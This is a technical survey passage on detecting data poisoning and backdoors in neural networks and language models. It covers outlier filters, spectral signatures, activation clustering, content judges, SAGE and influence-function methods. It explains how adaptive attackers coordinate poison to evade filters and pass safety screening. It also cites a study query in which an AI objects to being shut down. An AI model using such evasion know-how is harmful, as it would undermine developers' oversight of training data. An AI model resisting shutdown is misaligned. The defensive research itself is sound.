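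In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied five filters that use different criteria for what is unusual.

| Filter | Discards examples that |
|---|---|
| Centroid | lie far from the mean of their class |
| Slab | lie far from that mean along the line joining the two class means, ignoring all other directions |
| Nearest neighbour | lie far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |
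| Loss | have a high loss under a model trained on all the data |
| Subspace | lie far from the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data |

The developer sets the threshold so that the filter discards a fixed share of each class. These filters defeated every existing attack that Koh and colleagues tried, but none of those attacks was designed to evade them. The loss filter is also less reliable for neural networks, because they can fit even random labels.

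### Spectral signatures

Pixel distances between images are a poor guide to backdoors because ordinary images vary so much. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) instead looks for outliers in a network's activations. Training strengthens the network's response to a trigger, so poisoned images should stand out more in the later layers than in the raw pixels.

Their method has six steps:

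1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. For each label, collect the activations that a late layer produces for every example with that label.
3. Subtract the mean activations of the class from each example's activations.
4. Find the top singular direction, which is the direction in which the centred activations vary most.
5. Score each example by the square of its position along that direction.
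6. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

The developer has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. The method removes 1.5 times that number from each class.

Suppose ten training images are labeled "bird", and the chosen layer has only two activations. Six ordinary birds have activations (0, 0), two unusual birds have (0, 4) and (0, −4), and two poisoned images each have (5, 0). The mean is (1, 0). Subtracting it puts the ordinary birds at (−1, 0), the unusual ones at (−1, 4) and (−1, −4), and the poisoned images at (4, 0).

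The squares of the first activation now sum to 8 × 1 + 2 × 16 = 40, and the squares of the second sum to 2 × 16 = 32. The two activations are uncorrelated, so the top direction is the first activation. Every clean image scores 1 and both poisoned images score 16.

Screening by plain distance from the mean would remove the wrong images. The unusual birds are √17, or about 4.12, from the mean, while the poisoned images are only 4 away, so discarding the two furthest images would remove two genuine birds. A similar problem occurs in real networks, where Tran and colleagues found that the lengths of clean and poisoned activations overlapped substantially.

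The spectral method fails when the poison is too rare. With one poisoned image instead of two, the squares of the first activation sum to only about 22, so the second activation becomes the top direction. The unusual birds then score 16, and the poisoned image scores 0.

Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate poisoned examples from clean ones almost completely if the two groups' means are far enough apart. When a share ε of a class is poisoned and neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, a squared distance of at least 6σ²/ε is enough. The guarantee therefore requires means about 11σ apart with 5% poison and about 77σ apart with 0.1%. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, and the method may work when the condition fails, but the formula shows why rarer poison has to stand out more.

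They tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images, with triggers as small as one pixel, to a class of 5,000. Adding backdoored car images to the cat class raised the largest singular value, which measures variation along the top direction, from 1,017 to 1,884. The second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

In the main results, the backdoor worked on 74% to nearly 100% of test images before cleaning. After cleaning and retraining, the rate was at most 8.3%, and always within one percentage point of the error rate of a network trained on clean data. Cleaning didn't have to remove every poisoned image. In one case, 57 of 250 remained, but the backdoor then worked only 2% of the time. The same method did not detect the poison when applied to raw pixels.

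The method also discards a lot of clean data, because the developer doesn't know which class to suspect. With a limit of 500, it removes 750 images from each of the ten classes. If the attacker targeted only one class, at least 7,000 of the 7,500 removed images are clean.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) observe in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that a network can give two images the same label for different reasons. It recognises a real speed-limit sign by the sign's own features. A network with a backdoor may also label a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign, because it detects both the stop sign and the sticker. The activations for images given the speed-limit label should therefore form two groups.

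The method trains a network on the suspect data and records each example's activations in the last hidden layer. For each class, it compresses each example's activations to about ten numbers, then splits the examples into two clusters with k-means, which groups each example with the nearer of two centres.

K-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the developer still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Comparing their sizes is a quick test. Classes with 15% poison split almost exactly 85 to 15, while clean classes usually split more evenly, though sometimes 70 to 30. Measuring how distinct the clusters are also helped, but two poisoned classes scored no higher than some clean ones.

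The most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and have it classify the examples in that cluster. The new network mostly gave legitimate images their recorded label and poisoned images the label of their original class.

On handwritten digits with 10% poison, clustering sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% when the researchers clustered raw pixels. It made no errors on traffic signs or film reviews. The developer can also inspect the clusters. The film review attack added a made-up signature to positive reviews and labelled them negative, and a summary of the smaller cluster showed the signature alongside words such as "good" and "funny".

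These conditions favoured detection because the triggers were conspicuous and poisoned examples made up 10% to 33% of the affected class in most tests. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clean and poisoned activations separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10.

### When poison does not stand out

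*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. The researchers ran the filter only on the class containing the poisoned images and set it to select 135 images, although only 100 were poisoned. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the poisoned images, while a random selection of the same size would have included about 15. As with the single poisoned bird, the top direction apparently reflected natural variation.

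De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) argue in *Have You Poisoned My Data?* that methods based on last-layer outliers assume poisoned examples will be outliers there, which holds for feature collision but not always for gradient matching. Because these methods look for departures from the majority, they also fail when poison makes up too much of a class. They can miss very rare poison too, so they work best between these extremes.

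De Gaspari and colleagues instead look for images that resemble the wrong class. They run each image through a pretrained network and summarise it by the means and variances of its activations at several layers. They remove the image if this summary is closer to another class's average than to the average for its labelled class. They reason that a clean-label attack can succeed only by moving its images towards the target's class. In their tests, the poisoned images that the filter missed had little effect on the model. The approach needs a robust pretrained network, and they tested it only for training a new classifier on top of such a network.

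Researchers are still adapting the older methods to new kinds of data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for instance, applies spectral signatures to models of computer code. The attacks it examined on these models always succeeded, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

### Screening by content

Developers of language models can also screen text by its meaning. A moderation classifier recognises fixed categories of harmful content. A language-model judge reads each example with written instructions on what to look for, so a developer can change its criteria without retraining it.

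Both need a description of what is harmful, in the form of labelled examples or instructions. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) compared judges with different amounts of information. One had no information about the attack, so it had to read 1,000 examples, list suspicious themes and remove examples that matched them. Another received a full account of the attack, including its target.

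Content filters work well when the fault is visible in the example and matches the description the filter was given, as with the bad medical and financial advice in the previous section. Paulo and colleagues found that a simple harmfulness score can even identify examples that strongly affect emergent misalignment. But a judge that reads examples one at a time can't detect effects that arise only when examples are combined.

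A filter can also miss examples if it is based on a vague idea of the harm. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system that predicts, before any training, whether a dataset will make a model worse in a particular way, such as more sycophantic. A language model investigates the dataset and scores how coherently and broadly the data encourages bad behaviour. A simple statistical model then combines these scores with how often that failure usually appears and how prone the target model already is to it.

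The system scored 0.80 on models and datasets it had not seen, using a ranking measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Leading language models that the researchers simply asked for a forecast scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

The researchers then gave these forecasts to a classifier that judged individual examples. The test set contained 500 harmless answers, 250 pieces of sycophantic business advice and 250 deliberately poor answers to coding questions. With the forecasts, the classifier found problematic examples that both OpenAI's fine-tuning filter and the same classifier without forecasts had missed. The researchers had intentionally made the test hard by building their harmful datasets from examples that got past a safety monitor.

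It is less clear whether such filtering makes models safer. The researchers used it to remove examples from a set of 1,000 ordinary chat examples that had already passed moderation, then fine-tuned four models on the remainder. In multiple-choice tests, this added less misalignment than the other filtering methods for three models and tied for the fourth. But it did not consistently beat deleting the same number of examples at random, and in open-ended tests of GPT-4.1 the benefit was within the margin of error.

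### Comparing images with verified examples

*SAGE* uses a few confirmed cases instead of a general description of poison. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the developer has 22 verified images from the suspect dataset: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

Fitting a classifier to 22 images would mostly mean memorising them, so the method trains nothing on them. It trains a network on CIFAR-100, a separate image collection, to place images of the same class close together. It then compares every unverified image with the 22 references and calculates

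score = Σ g × e^(τs) / Σ e^(τs),

where each sum runs over the references, s is the similarity between the two images' features, and g is 1 for a poisoned reference and 0 for a clean one. The number τ controls how much the closest references dominate. The method removes an image if its score is at least 0.5.

Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned references and 0.6 to all twenty clean ones. With τ = 13, each poisoned reference counts about 49 times as much as a clean one, so the score is 98.8/118.8, or 0.83, and the method removes the image. With τ = 3.5, the score would be 0.22. The paper reports values of τ close to both of these for what appear to be the same settings, so it is unclear how much extra weight the main experiments gave to more similar references.

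The method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average against feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching attacks. It removed 769 to 995 images, less than 2% of the dataset, with 35% to 51% of them clean. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. On TinyImageNet, the method found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but the attack success rate still fell from 30% to 10%.

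The success rates for gradient matching are hard to interpret. At the smallest pixel change, three other defences each removed fewer than 60 of the 500 poisoned images, yet the attack's success rate fell from 75% to between 10% and 20%. Accuracy on ordinary images also fell by 5 to 7 percentage points with these defences, and by 5 points with SAGE. Something other than removing poisoned images, perhaps a difference in training, may therefore have weakened the attack. The number of poisoned images found is stronger evidence that the method works.

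Clean-label backdoors were harder to remove. The table gives the percentage of test images on which the trigger worked after each defence. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures, and FLARE looks for abnormal activations across all layers.

| Backdoor attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2 | 13.1 | 4.3 | 12.4 | 4.5 |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7 | 27.2 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 7.0 |
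| Wicked-Blended | 93.8 | 46.2 | 93.8 | 56.1 | 10.2 |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7 | 34.0 | 93.8 | 76.1 | 7.2 |
| Accuracy without the trigger | 94.5–95.2 | 92.8–94.9 | 90.2–94.7 | 90.5–94.3 | 45.9–55.1 |

Activation clustering nearly eliminated one backdoor and had almost no effect on the other three. FLARE suppressed all four but made the classifier wrong about half the time. The method based on verified examples preserved accuracy, but the triggers still worked on 13% to 46% of images.

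The defence also requires someone to have already found two poisoned images. If 1% of the dataset is poisoned, a perfect inspector would have to check about 200 random images to find two. *SAGE* cites a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of images with this kind of subtle change. At that rate, an inspector would have to check about 1,400. Twenty-two verified images are still far fewer than the 100 to 10,000 clean ones that comparable defences require. The researchers did not test what happens when one of the verified images is wrongly marked as clean or poisoned, or when the attacker designs the poison with this defence in mind.

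### Attackers who anticipate the filter

Koh and colleagues tested their five outlier filters against attackers who planned for them. The attackers added 3% poison to the training data of a linear spam classifier, and the developer discarded the most unusual 5% of each class. This would have removed all the poison if the filter had ranked it as the most unusual data, but errors on test emails rose from 3% to 24%. On film reviews, errors rose from 12% to 29%.

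These attackers knew the clean data, the training procedure and the test set. Without the test set, they still raised the error on spam to between 11% and 19%. The attacks were less effective on two image datasets.

The filters fail because they are suited to errors that arise independently, such as typing mistakes. Suppose a filter caps the length of each example's gradient at 1. The gradients of thirty independent errors, pointing in random directions, largely cancel and typically add up to a length of about √30, or 5.5. An attacker can choose thirty examples whose gradients all point the same way and add up to a length of 30. Coordinated examples can also make one another look normal, because the developer calculates what is normal from the same contaminated data.

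Determined attackers can also evade content filters. Draganov and colleagues found that poison can survive filtering even when the defender knows exactly how the attacker placed it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### The cost of false alarms

Even a filter that catches every bad example may be of little use for identifying them. Suppose a pretraining dataset of 100 million documents contains 250 bad ones, the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor. A filter flags all 250, but also flags 0.1% of clean documents by mistake. It therefore flags

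250 + 0.001 × 99,999,750 ≈ 100,250 documents,

of which about one in 400 is bad. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 1,670 hours to check them all. For half the flagged documents to be bad, the false-positive rate would have to be about 2.5 in a million.

Tests on small datasets can hide this problem because poison is much more common in them. In the CIFAR-10 tests of *SAGE*, one image in 100 was poisoned, so roughly half or more of the removed images were poisoned even though the method wrongly removed 0.6% to 1.0% of the clean ones. At the same error rates, it would flag about 550,000 to a million clean documents in the larger dataset. Draganov and colleagues set one of their word-frequency filters to a 5% false-positive rate, which would flag five million.

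A developer who only wants to prevent harm could delete everything the filter flags. Losing 0.1% of a dataset matters little if the false alarms are scattered at random, but it matters more if they are concentrated in a rare language or specialised subject. The filter might not need to catch every bad document, since 100 were too few to create the gibberish backdoor in the pretraining experiments. But deletion doesn't show which documents were malicious or who supplied them.

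A second filter could reduce the number of false positives. If it also had a false-positive rate of 0.1% and its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, about 100 clean documents would remain alongside the 250 bad ones. But two filters that use similar features will often flag the same clean documents, so the reduction could be much smaller.

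## Estimating each example's influence from gradients

Influence functions trace an observed behaviour to training examples without retraining the model for each example. They use the gradients of a single trained model to estimate how the behaviour would change if a given example had slightly more or less weight. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to find data points with an outsized effect on a fitted model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

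### Deriving the formula

Suppose training has found the parameters w* that minimise the mean loss L(w). Now give one example, z, a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

L(w) + ε × ℓ(w; z).

The minimum moves to w* + Δ. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

0 = ∇L(w* + Δ) + ε × ∇ℓ(w* + Δ; z),

where ∇ stands for the gradient. Because the move is small, ∇L changes by about HΔ. Here H is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, which records how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter moves. ∇L was zero at w*, and the change in ∇ℓ is negligible after multiplying by ε. This leaves

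0 ≈ HΔ + ε × ∇ℓ(w*; z), so Δ ≈ −ε × H⁻¹∇ℓ(w*; z).

Let f(w) be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a particular harmful answer. The shift in parameters changes f by about ∇f · Δ. Dividing by ε gives the change per unit of added weight:

influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓ(w*; z).

The gradient ∇ℓ is z's remaining pull on the parameters at the end of training. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks this pull in directions where the training loss curves steeply, because moving the parameters that way would quickly worsen the model's fit to the other examples. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points. The gradient ∇f then isolates the part of the parameter change that affects the behaviour.

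The minus sign appears because training moves against the gradient. If f is the log-probability of a harmful answer, a positive influence means that the example made the answer more likely. If f is a loss, it means that the example made the model worse at whatever the loss measures.

Each example already has a weight of 1/n in the mean, so removing one means setting ε = −1/n. The predicted change in f is therefore −1/n times the influence.

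### The formula on ten numbers

A simple example is a model consisting of a single number m, which estimates the mean of ten values, nine 1s and one −9. With the loss (m − y)², the best estimate is m = 0. The loss has curvature 2, and if the behaviour of interest is m itself, ∇f is 1.

At m = 0, the gradient of the loss on the −9 is 2 × (0 + 9) = 18, so its influence is −1 × ½ × 18 = −9. The formula predicts that removing it will raise the estimate by 0.9. The true increase is 1, since only 1s remain. For one of the 1s, the gradient is −2 and the influence is 1, so the predicted change is −0.10, compared with a true change of −0.11.

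Both predictions are 10% too small because the formula uses the curvature from all ten examples, but removing an example also removes its share of the curvature. With a million examples, the error would be one part in a million.

The error is much larger when the removed example supplies most of the curvature. In the BadGD illustration, adding one example with x = −9 and y = 1 to nine with x = 1 and y = 1 moved the model f(x) = wx from w = 1 to w = 0. An example's curvature is 2x², which is 162 for the added example and 2 for each of the others, so the mean over all ten is 18. The added example's gradient at w = 0 is also 18. The formula therefore predicts that removing it will raise w by 0.1, but w returns to 1.

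The formula still ranks the added example first, because it predicts a change of only −0.011 for each of the others, which is almost exactly right. An investigator could therefore use the ranking to find the bad example, but the score underestimates its effect tenfold.

### From the formula to a usable method

Inverting the curvature matrix of a neural network is impractical, a problem also faced by attackers who wanted to know how the trained parameters respond to the data. Koh and Liang instead used an iterative method that only multiplies the matrix by vectors, and each multiplication takes about as long as calculating a gradient. They used this method to find H⁻¹∇f. This vector depends on the behaviour but not on the training example, so they calculated it once and took its dot product with each example's gradient.

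For a logistic regression that recognised handwritten digits, the predicted effects of removing training examples closely matched the effects measured by removing them and retraining. For a neural network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.86 for the 100 most influential examples. However, this second test was less demanding, because after each removal the researchers continued training from the trained parameters for 30,000 steps instead of starting from scratch.

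They also checked whether the curvature term, H⁻¹, matters, using a classifier that distinguished 1s from 7s. Without H⁻¹, every training image of a 7 came out as helpful for recognising a particular 7, and every 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative. With the full formula, many of the 7s came out as harmful.

In another experiment, they trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. Of the 24 children in the data, they had removed 20 who had not returned, leaving four, three of whom had returned. The model misclassified many children in the test set. When they computed each training patient's influence on one of these errors, the four children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The model's weights did not reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being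 a child.

Attackers can use the formula too. Koh and Liang trained only the last layer of a classifier that distinguishes dogs from fish. By making an invisible change to one of the 1,800 training images, they reversed the model's answer on a chosen test image. This worked for 57% of the test images they tried.

### EK-FAC for language models

The derivation assumes that training stops at a unique minimum, which is rarely true of a neural network. Training usually ends early, and a network with more parameters than examples can have many equally good minima. The loss may then be flat or curve downwards in some directions, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the formula is undefined under these conditions.

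Researchers usually replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, G, and add a small constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. G comes from treating the model's outputs as a linear function of its parameters, so its curvature is never negative for standard losses. Damping ensures that no direction is completely flat.

Model size is a further problem. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) worked with models of up to 52 billion parameters. The full curvature matrix of the largest would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so they approximated it with eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC).

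EK-FAC ignores interactions between parameters in different layers, so each layer has its own smaller curvature matrix. Within a layer, the gradient for a weight is the activation that enters it times the gradient at the output it feeds. The curvature is an average of products of these quantities. EK-FAC begins by assuming that activations and output gradients vary independently, so it can average each separately and multiply the results. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a matrix of a trillion entries with two of a million each.

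The "eigenvalue correction" removes part of the resulting error. Suppose a layer has one weight, and the activation and the output gradient are both 2 on half the examples and both 0 on the rest. The true curvature is the average of activation² × gradient², which is (16 + 0)/2 = 8. Averaging activation² and gradient² separately and then multiplying gives only 2 × 2 = 4. EK-FAC keeps the main directions that the two smaller matrices imply, but measures the curvature along each direction from the data, which gives 8 here. In a larger layer, the directions may still be slightly wrong.

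For a layer with equal numbers of inputs and outputs, EK-FAC stores three times as many numbers as the layer has weights. Grosse and colleagues applied it only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a language model's parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed. They needed to fit the approximation only once per model.

After that, calculating a gradient for every candidate training document took the most compute. Doing so for the whole pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining, which the researchers put at millions of dollars for the leading models of the time. One shortcut was to score only the 10,000 text sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This takes little compute, but it excludes any document that influenced the model without sharing the query's words. The other shortcut was to compress the gradients of many queries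 so that hundreds fitted in memory, then compare each training gradient with all of them in a single pass. This let the researchers search at least 10 million sequences, still a fraction of the corpus.

The results suggest a typical answer has no single source. An influence of 1 would mean adding another copy of a sequence multiplies the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. For the eight queries whose distributions the researchers plotted, no sequence reached 1, and values above 0.1 were rare. Influence was still very uneven. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

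These were ordinary pretraining data and queries about knowledge, reasoning and role-play, so a backdoor planted with 250 near-identical documents might look different. The study also covered only pretrained models, although some of the answers analyzed came from a fine-tuned assistant.

### Adding up an example's effects during training

Influence functions use only the model from the end of training. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, a method that follows the training run instead. In the ideal form of TracIn, the investigator records the loss on a test example before and after every step, and credits the reduction to the training example used in that step. The credits add up exactly to the total reduction in the test example's loss.

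In the earlier ordering example, the model f(x) = wx starts at w = 0. Training on A (x = 1, y = 1) moves w to 0.2, and then training on B (x = 2, y = 0) moves it to 0.04. For a test example with x = 1 and y = 1, the loss falls from 1 to 0.64 after A and rises to 0.92 after B. A therefore gets a credit of 0.36 and B gets −0.28, which add up to the total reduction of 0.08.

These credits don't measure what would happen without each example. If training had used only B, w would have stayed at 0 and the test loss at 1. Removing A therefore raises the final loss by only 0.08, not 0.36, because B's step would also have been different. TracIn credits A for its own step but ignores the effect of that step on later ones.

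Recording every step for every test example is impractical, so Pruthi and colleagues use an approximation. As in gradient matching, a small step on one example lowers the test loss by about the learning rate times the dot product of the two examples' gradients. They calculate this product at a few checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and add the results:

TracIn score = Σ (learning rate) × ∇ℓ(wᵢ; z) · ∇ℓ(wᵢ; test),

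where wᵢ are the parameters at checkpoint i. A positive score means that the example helped to reduce the test loss. No curvature matrix is necessary.

The method was tested on CIFAR-10 after 10% of the training images were given a wrong label. It ranked all the images by how strongly each influenced its own loss, and over 80% of the mislabelled images were in the top 20% of the ranking. Influence functions and another earlier method placed fewer than 50% of them in their top 20%. All three methods used only the network's last layer, so the comparison did not test influence functions computed over the whole network.

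On handwritten digits, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than scores from the last checkpoint did. By the end of training, the loss had flattened and the gradients were small. This could make poisoned examples harder to trace, since a network that has memorised a poisoned example has almost no gradient left on it.

Pruthi and colleagues also argue that removing one example is the wrong test when a dataset contains near-copies. Suppose the BadGD illustration had two copies of the bad example, so that training settled at w = −0.05. Removing one copy would move w only to 0, while removing both would move it to 1. Each copy therefore looks almost harmless when removed alone. TracIn avoids this by crediting each copy for the training steps that used it.

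The version that needs the least compute uses only the final model and compares the two gradients directly. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that some outlying examples have such large gradients that their scores are too high. Cosine similarity avoids this by dividing the score by the gradients' lengths, but it discards real differences in size. With the ten numbers above, it would give the −9 and each of the 1s scores of equal size and opposite sign.

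Paulo and colleagues used this cosine score to study emergent misalignment. To save memory, they compressed the gradients with random projections and used only the small set of adapter parameters they had fine-tuned. The scores were much faster to compute than EK-FAC's and largely agreed with them when they filtered the data and retrained.

### What influence functions estimate

After Koh and Liang's work, researchers found that influence functions were often poor predictors of the effects of retraining neural networks. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traced the mismatch between predicted and actual effects to five sources.

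A network trained from scratch can reach a different minimum from one that continues from existing parameters. Damping keeps the estimate close to those parameters, but real retraining doesn't. If training stopped early, continuing it changes the model for reasons unrelated to the missing example. These three sources accounted for most of the mismatch between the estimate and real retraining in every neural network the researchers tested, including image classifiers and a small language model. The other two sources, the linear approximation and the inexact solution of the equations, mattered much less.

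Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) rather than the effect of retraining. Researchers can calculate the PBRF directly by adjusting the trained model's parameters to raise the loss on the removed example. Two penalties limit the adjustment, one for changing the model's predictions on the training data and one for moving the parameters. The result shows how the trained model would change if it were made to partly forget one example while everything else stayed as stable as possible.

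The researchers compared influence estimates with three alternatives on handwritten digits. The table gives the correlation for each network.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

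The values in the first two columns are imprecise, because each comes from removing only 20 examples, one at a time. The examples were also chosen at random, and removing a random example usually has a tiny effect that is hard to distinguish from training noise. Koh and Liang tested the most influential examples, which may partly explain their much higher correlation.

Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. But the PBRF describes small changes around a finished model. An investigator may want to know whether a backdoor would have formed without certain documents, and that depends on the whole course of training. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations of a network during training. They tested EK-FAC against the PBRF, not against retraining, and did not study how well the PBRF reflects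 training.

In that test, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the older iterative method and orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries. Both methods were more accurate than the plain dot product of gradients. For a model with 810 million parameters, the training sequences that the dot product ranked highest had no noticeable connection to the query.

### When only the final model is available

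Someone who downloads an open model may have its training data but not its checkpoints or the exact training procedure. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that this person can't determine how much an example contributed in the past and can only measure how sensitive the model is to it now.

Wei and colleagues propose further training as the standard for measuring an example's influence. The investigator trains the final model a little more on the full dataset, then repeats this from the same starting point with one example left out. The example's score is the difference in behaviour between the two resulting models, which removes the effect of the extra training. Wei and colleagues averaged scores over 100 random orders of the data to reduce noise, though 10 or 20 achieved most of the benefit.

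They show mathematically that the gradient methods all approximate this procedure. If the change in parameters is small and curvature is ignored, the score reduces to the dot product of the two gradients. Including the curvature gives the damped influence function. Increasing the damping λ makes the influence function behave more like the dot product, because a large λ outweighs the differences in curvature between directions.

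In experiments on images, text and tables of numbers, the dot product matched further training best at first, but its match worsened as the extra training went on. Most influence function methods, including EK-FAC, were more stable but never matched as closely as the dot product did at its best. On CIFAR-10 and a set of film reviews, every method matched further training much less closely than on the tables.

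This seems to contradict Grosse and colleagues' finding that EK-FAC is more accurate than the dot product, but they used a different standard, the PBRF. It includes the same damping and restraint on predictions as the influence function, so it favours methods that account for curvature. Further training is closer to what developers do, but the result depends on how long the training lasts, and no one has established how long it should be. Neither standard directly measures what would have happened if the example had never been in the dataset.

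### Common words and long documents

A high score can also reflect something in the query other than the behaviour. In one of Grosse and colleagues' queries, an AI assistant answers that it objects to being shut down and would like to continue existing. For the model with 810 million parameters, the 20 highest-scoring sequences, one of which was about bishops in colonial America, all shared short runs of words with the query, such as "continue existing", but had little or no connection to its meaning.

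The top results for the 52-billion-parameter model shared few words with the query and were closer to it in theme. One was a passage of science fiction in which a ship's computer wants its crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert. Word overlap may therefore be a larger problem in small models. Even in larger models, sequences had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. Reversing the order reduced their influence almost to zero.

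*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, controls for shared vocabulary. It compares the 60,000 most influential sentences that do not contain the construction under study with 60,000 chosen because they share words with the test sentences. If removing the first group harms the model more, shared words alone can't explain the influence scores.

Another remedy is to build the query from contrasting answers. Paulo and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions, had another model rate how aligned each answer was, and gave better and worse answers opposite signs when combining their gradients. Features the answers share, such as being in English or giving advice, then tend to cancel out.

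In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) needed both a contrast and a unit smaller than the document. They first tried the standard approach. They trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a billion tokens of web text, and averaged the gradients from many toxic sentence completions to form a query. They then used EK-FAC to rank the training examples, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained the model from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but worsened perplexity by 21% and accuracy on a word-prediction task by 13%.

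The researchers found that highly ranked documents often contained many common, harmless tokens, such as punctuation and "the". They therefore subtracted the average gradient for non-toxic completions from the average gradient for toxic ones. When a document has only one toxic sentence, a single score for the whole document can miss that sentence or flag the harmless text along with it. A document's loss is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so its influence is also a sum over tokens, and the researchers could score each token separately.

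Taking the highest-scoring tokens still didn't work. Grosse and colleagues had noticed that documents whose influence came from only a few tokens often seemed irrelevant. Coalson and colleagues therefore prioritized documents with many tokens in the top 1% of scores and a high total score for those tokens. They selected these tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the training data.

During training, the researchers reversed the sign of the loss on the selected tokens instead of deleting them, so the model learned to make those tokens less likely in that context. For models trained from scratch, the table shows the percentage of prompts for which at least one of 25 completions was toxic. The comparison filter replaced training examples that a toxicity classifier had flagged.

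| Model | No protection | Toxicity filter | IF-Guide | Perplexity without and with IF-Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 56.0 | 30.4 | 5.4 | 25.8 → 26.8 |
| Pythia-410M | 57.5 | 33.4 | 8.5 | 20.8 → 21.9 |
| Pythia-1B | 59.1 | 35.7 | 6.5 | 18.7 → 22.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 59.3 | 35.0 | 8.5 | 17.8 → 23.0 |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity far more than the filter, but made the two larger models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers attribute this to the small training set. When they applied the method while fine-tuning existing models instead, perplexity rose by at most 6.5%.

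These figures are only indirect evidence that the scores identify the right tokens. Training against 2% of the data is a stronger intervention than removing it, so some of IF-Guide's advantage over the filter may come from the penalty. The same classifier chose the toxic queries and judged the results. With a different classifier that looks for implicit toxicity, the gap was smaller but still clear. For Pythia-1B, the rate fell from 56.3% to 41.0% with the filter and 23.0% with IF-Guide.

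Scoring a billion tokens with the Llama model would take 145 hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia processor. Using Pythia-160M and some further shortcuts cut this to 7.5 hours, and the smaller model's scores worked almost as well for training the larger models. Paulo and colleagues, by contrast, found that the rankings for bad advice depended on the model. The difference may arise because toxicity is tied to mostly the same words in models of different sizes, while the effect of bad advice on a model's general character depends more on what that model had already learned.

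## Finding the responsible examples by removing groups of them

Influence functions estimate the effect of leaving an example out, but an investigator can also measure it by removing data and retraining. Choosing what to remove is difficult because poisoned examples usually work as a group.

### Why removing one example can show nothing

Leave-one-out retraining scores an example by training the model again without it. Suppose an attacker adds 100 copies of a poisoned example, and any 50 of them are enough to create the backdoor. Removing any one copy leaves 99, so the backdoor still works and every copy gets a score of zero. An investigator would have to remove 51 copies at once to see a change, and a large dataset has far too many groups of 51 to test them all.

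Real backdoors can behave similarly. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained networks on random subsets of a CIFAR-10 dataset that contained 50 poisoned images, and measured how strongly each network predicted the attacker's label for a test image. Removing up to half of the data at random made no difference, so removing any single image from the full dataset had almost no effect.

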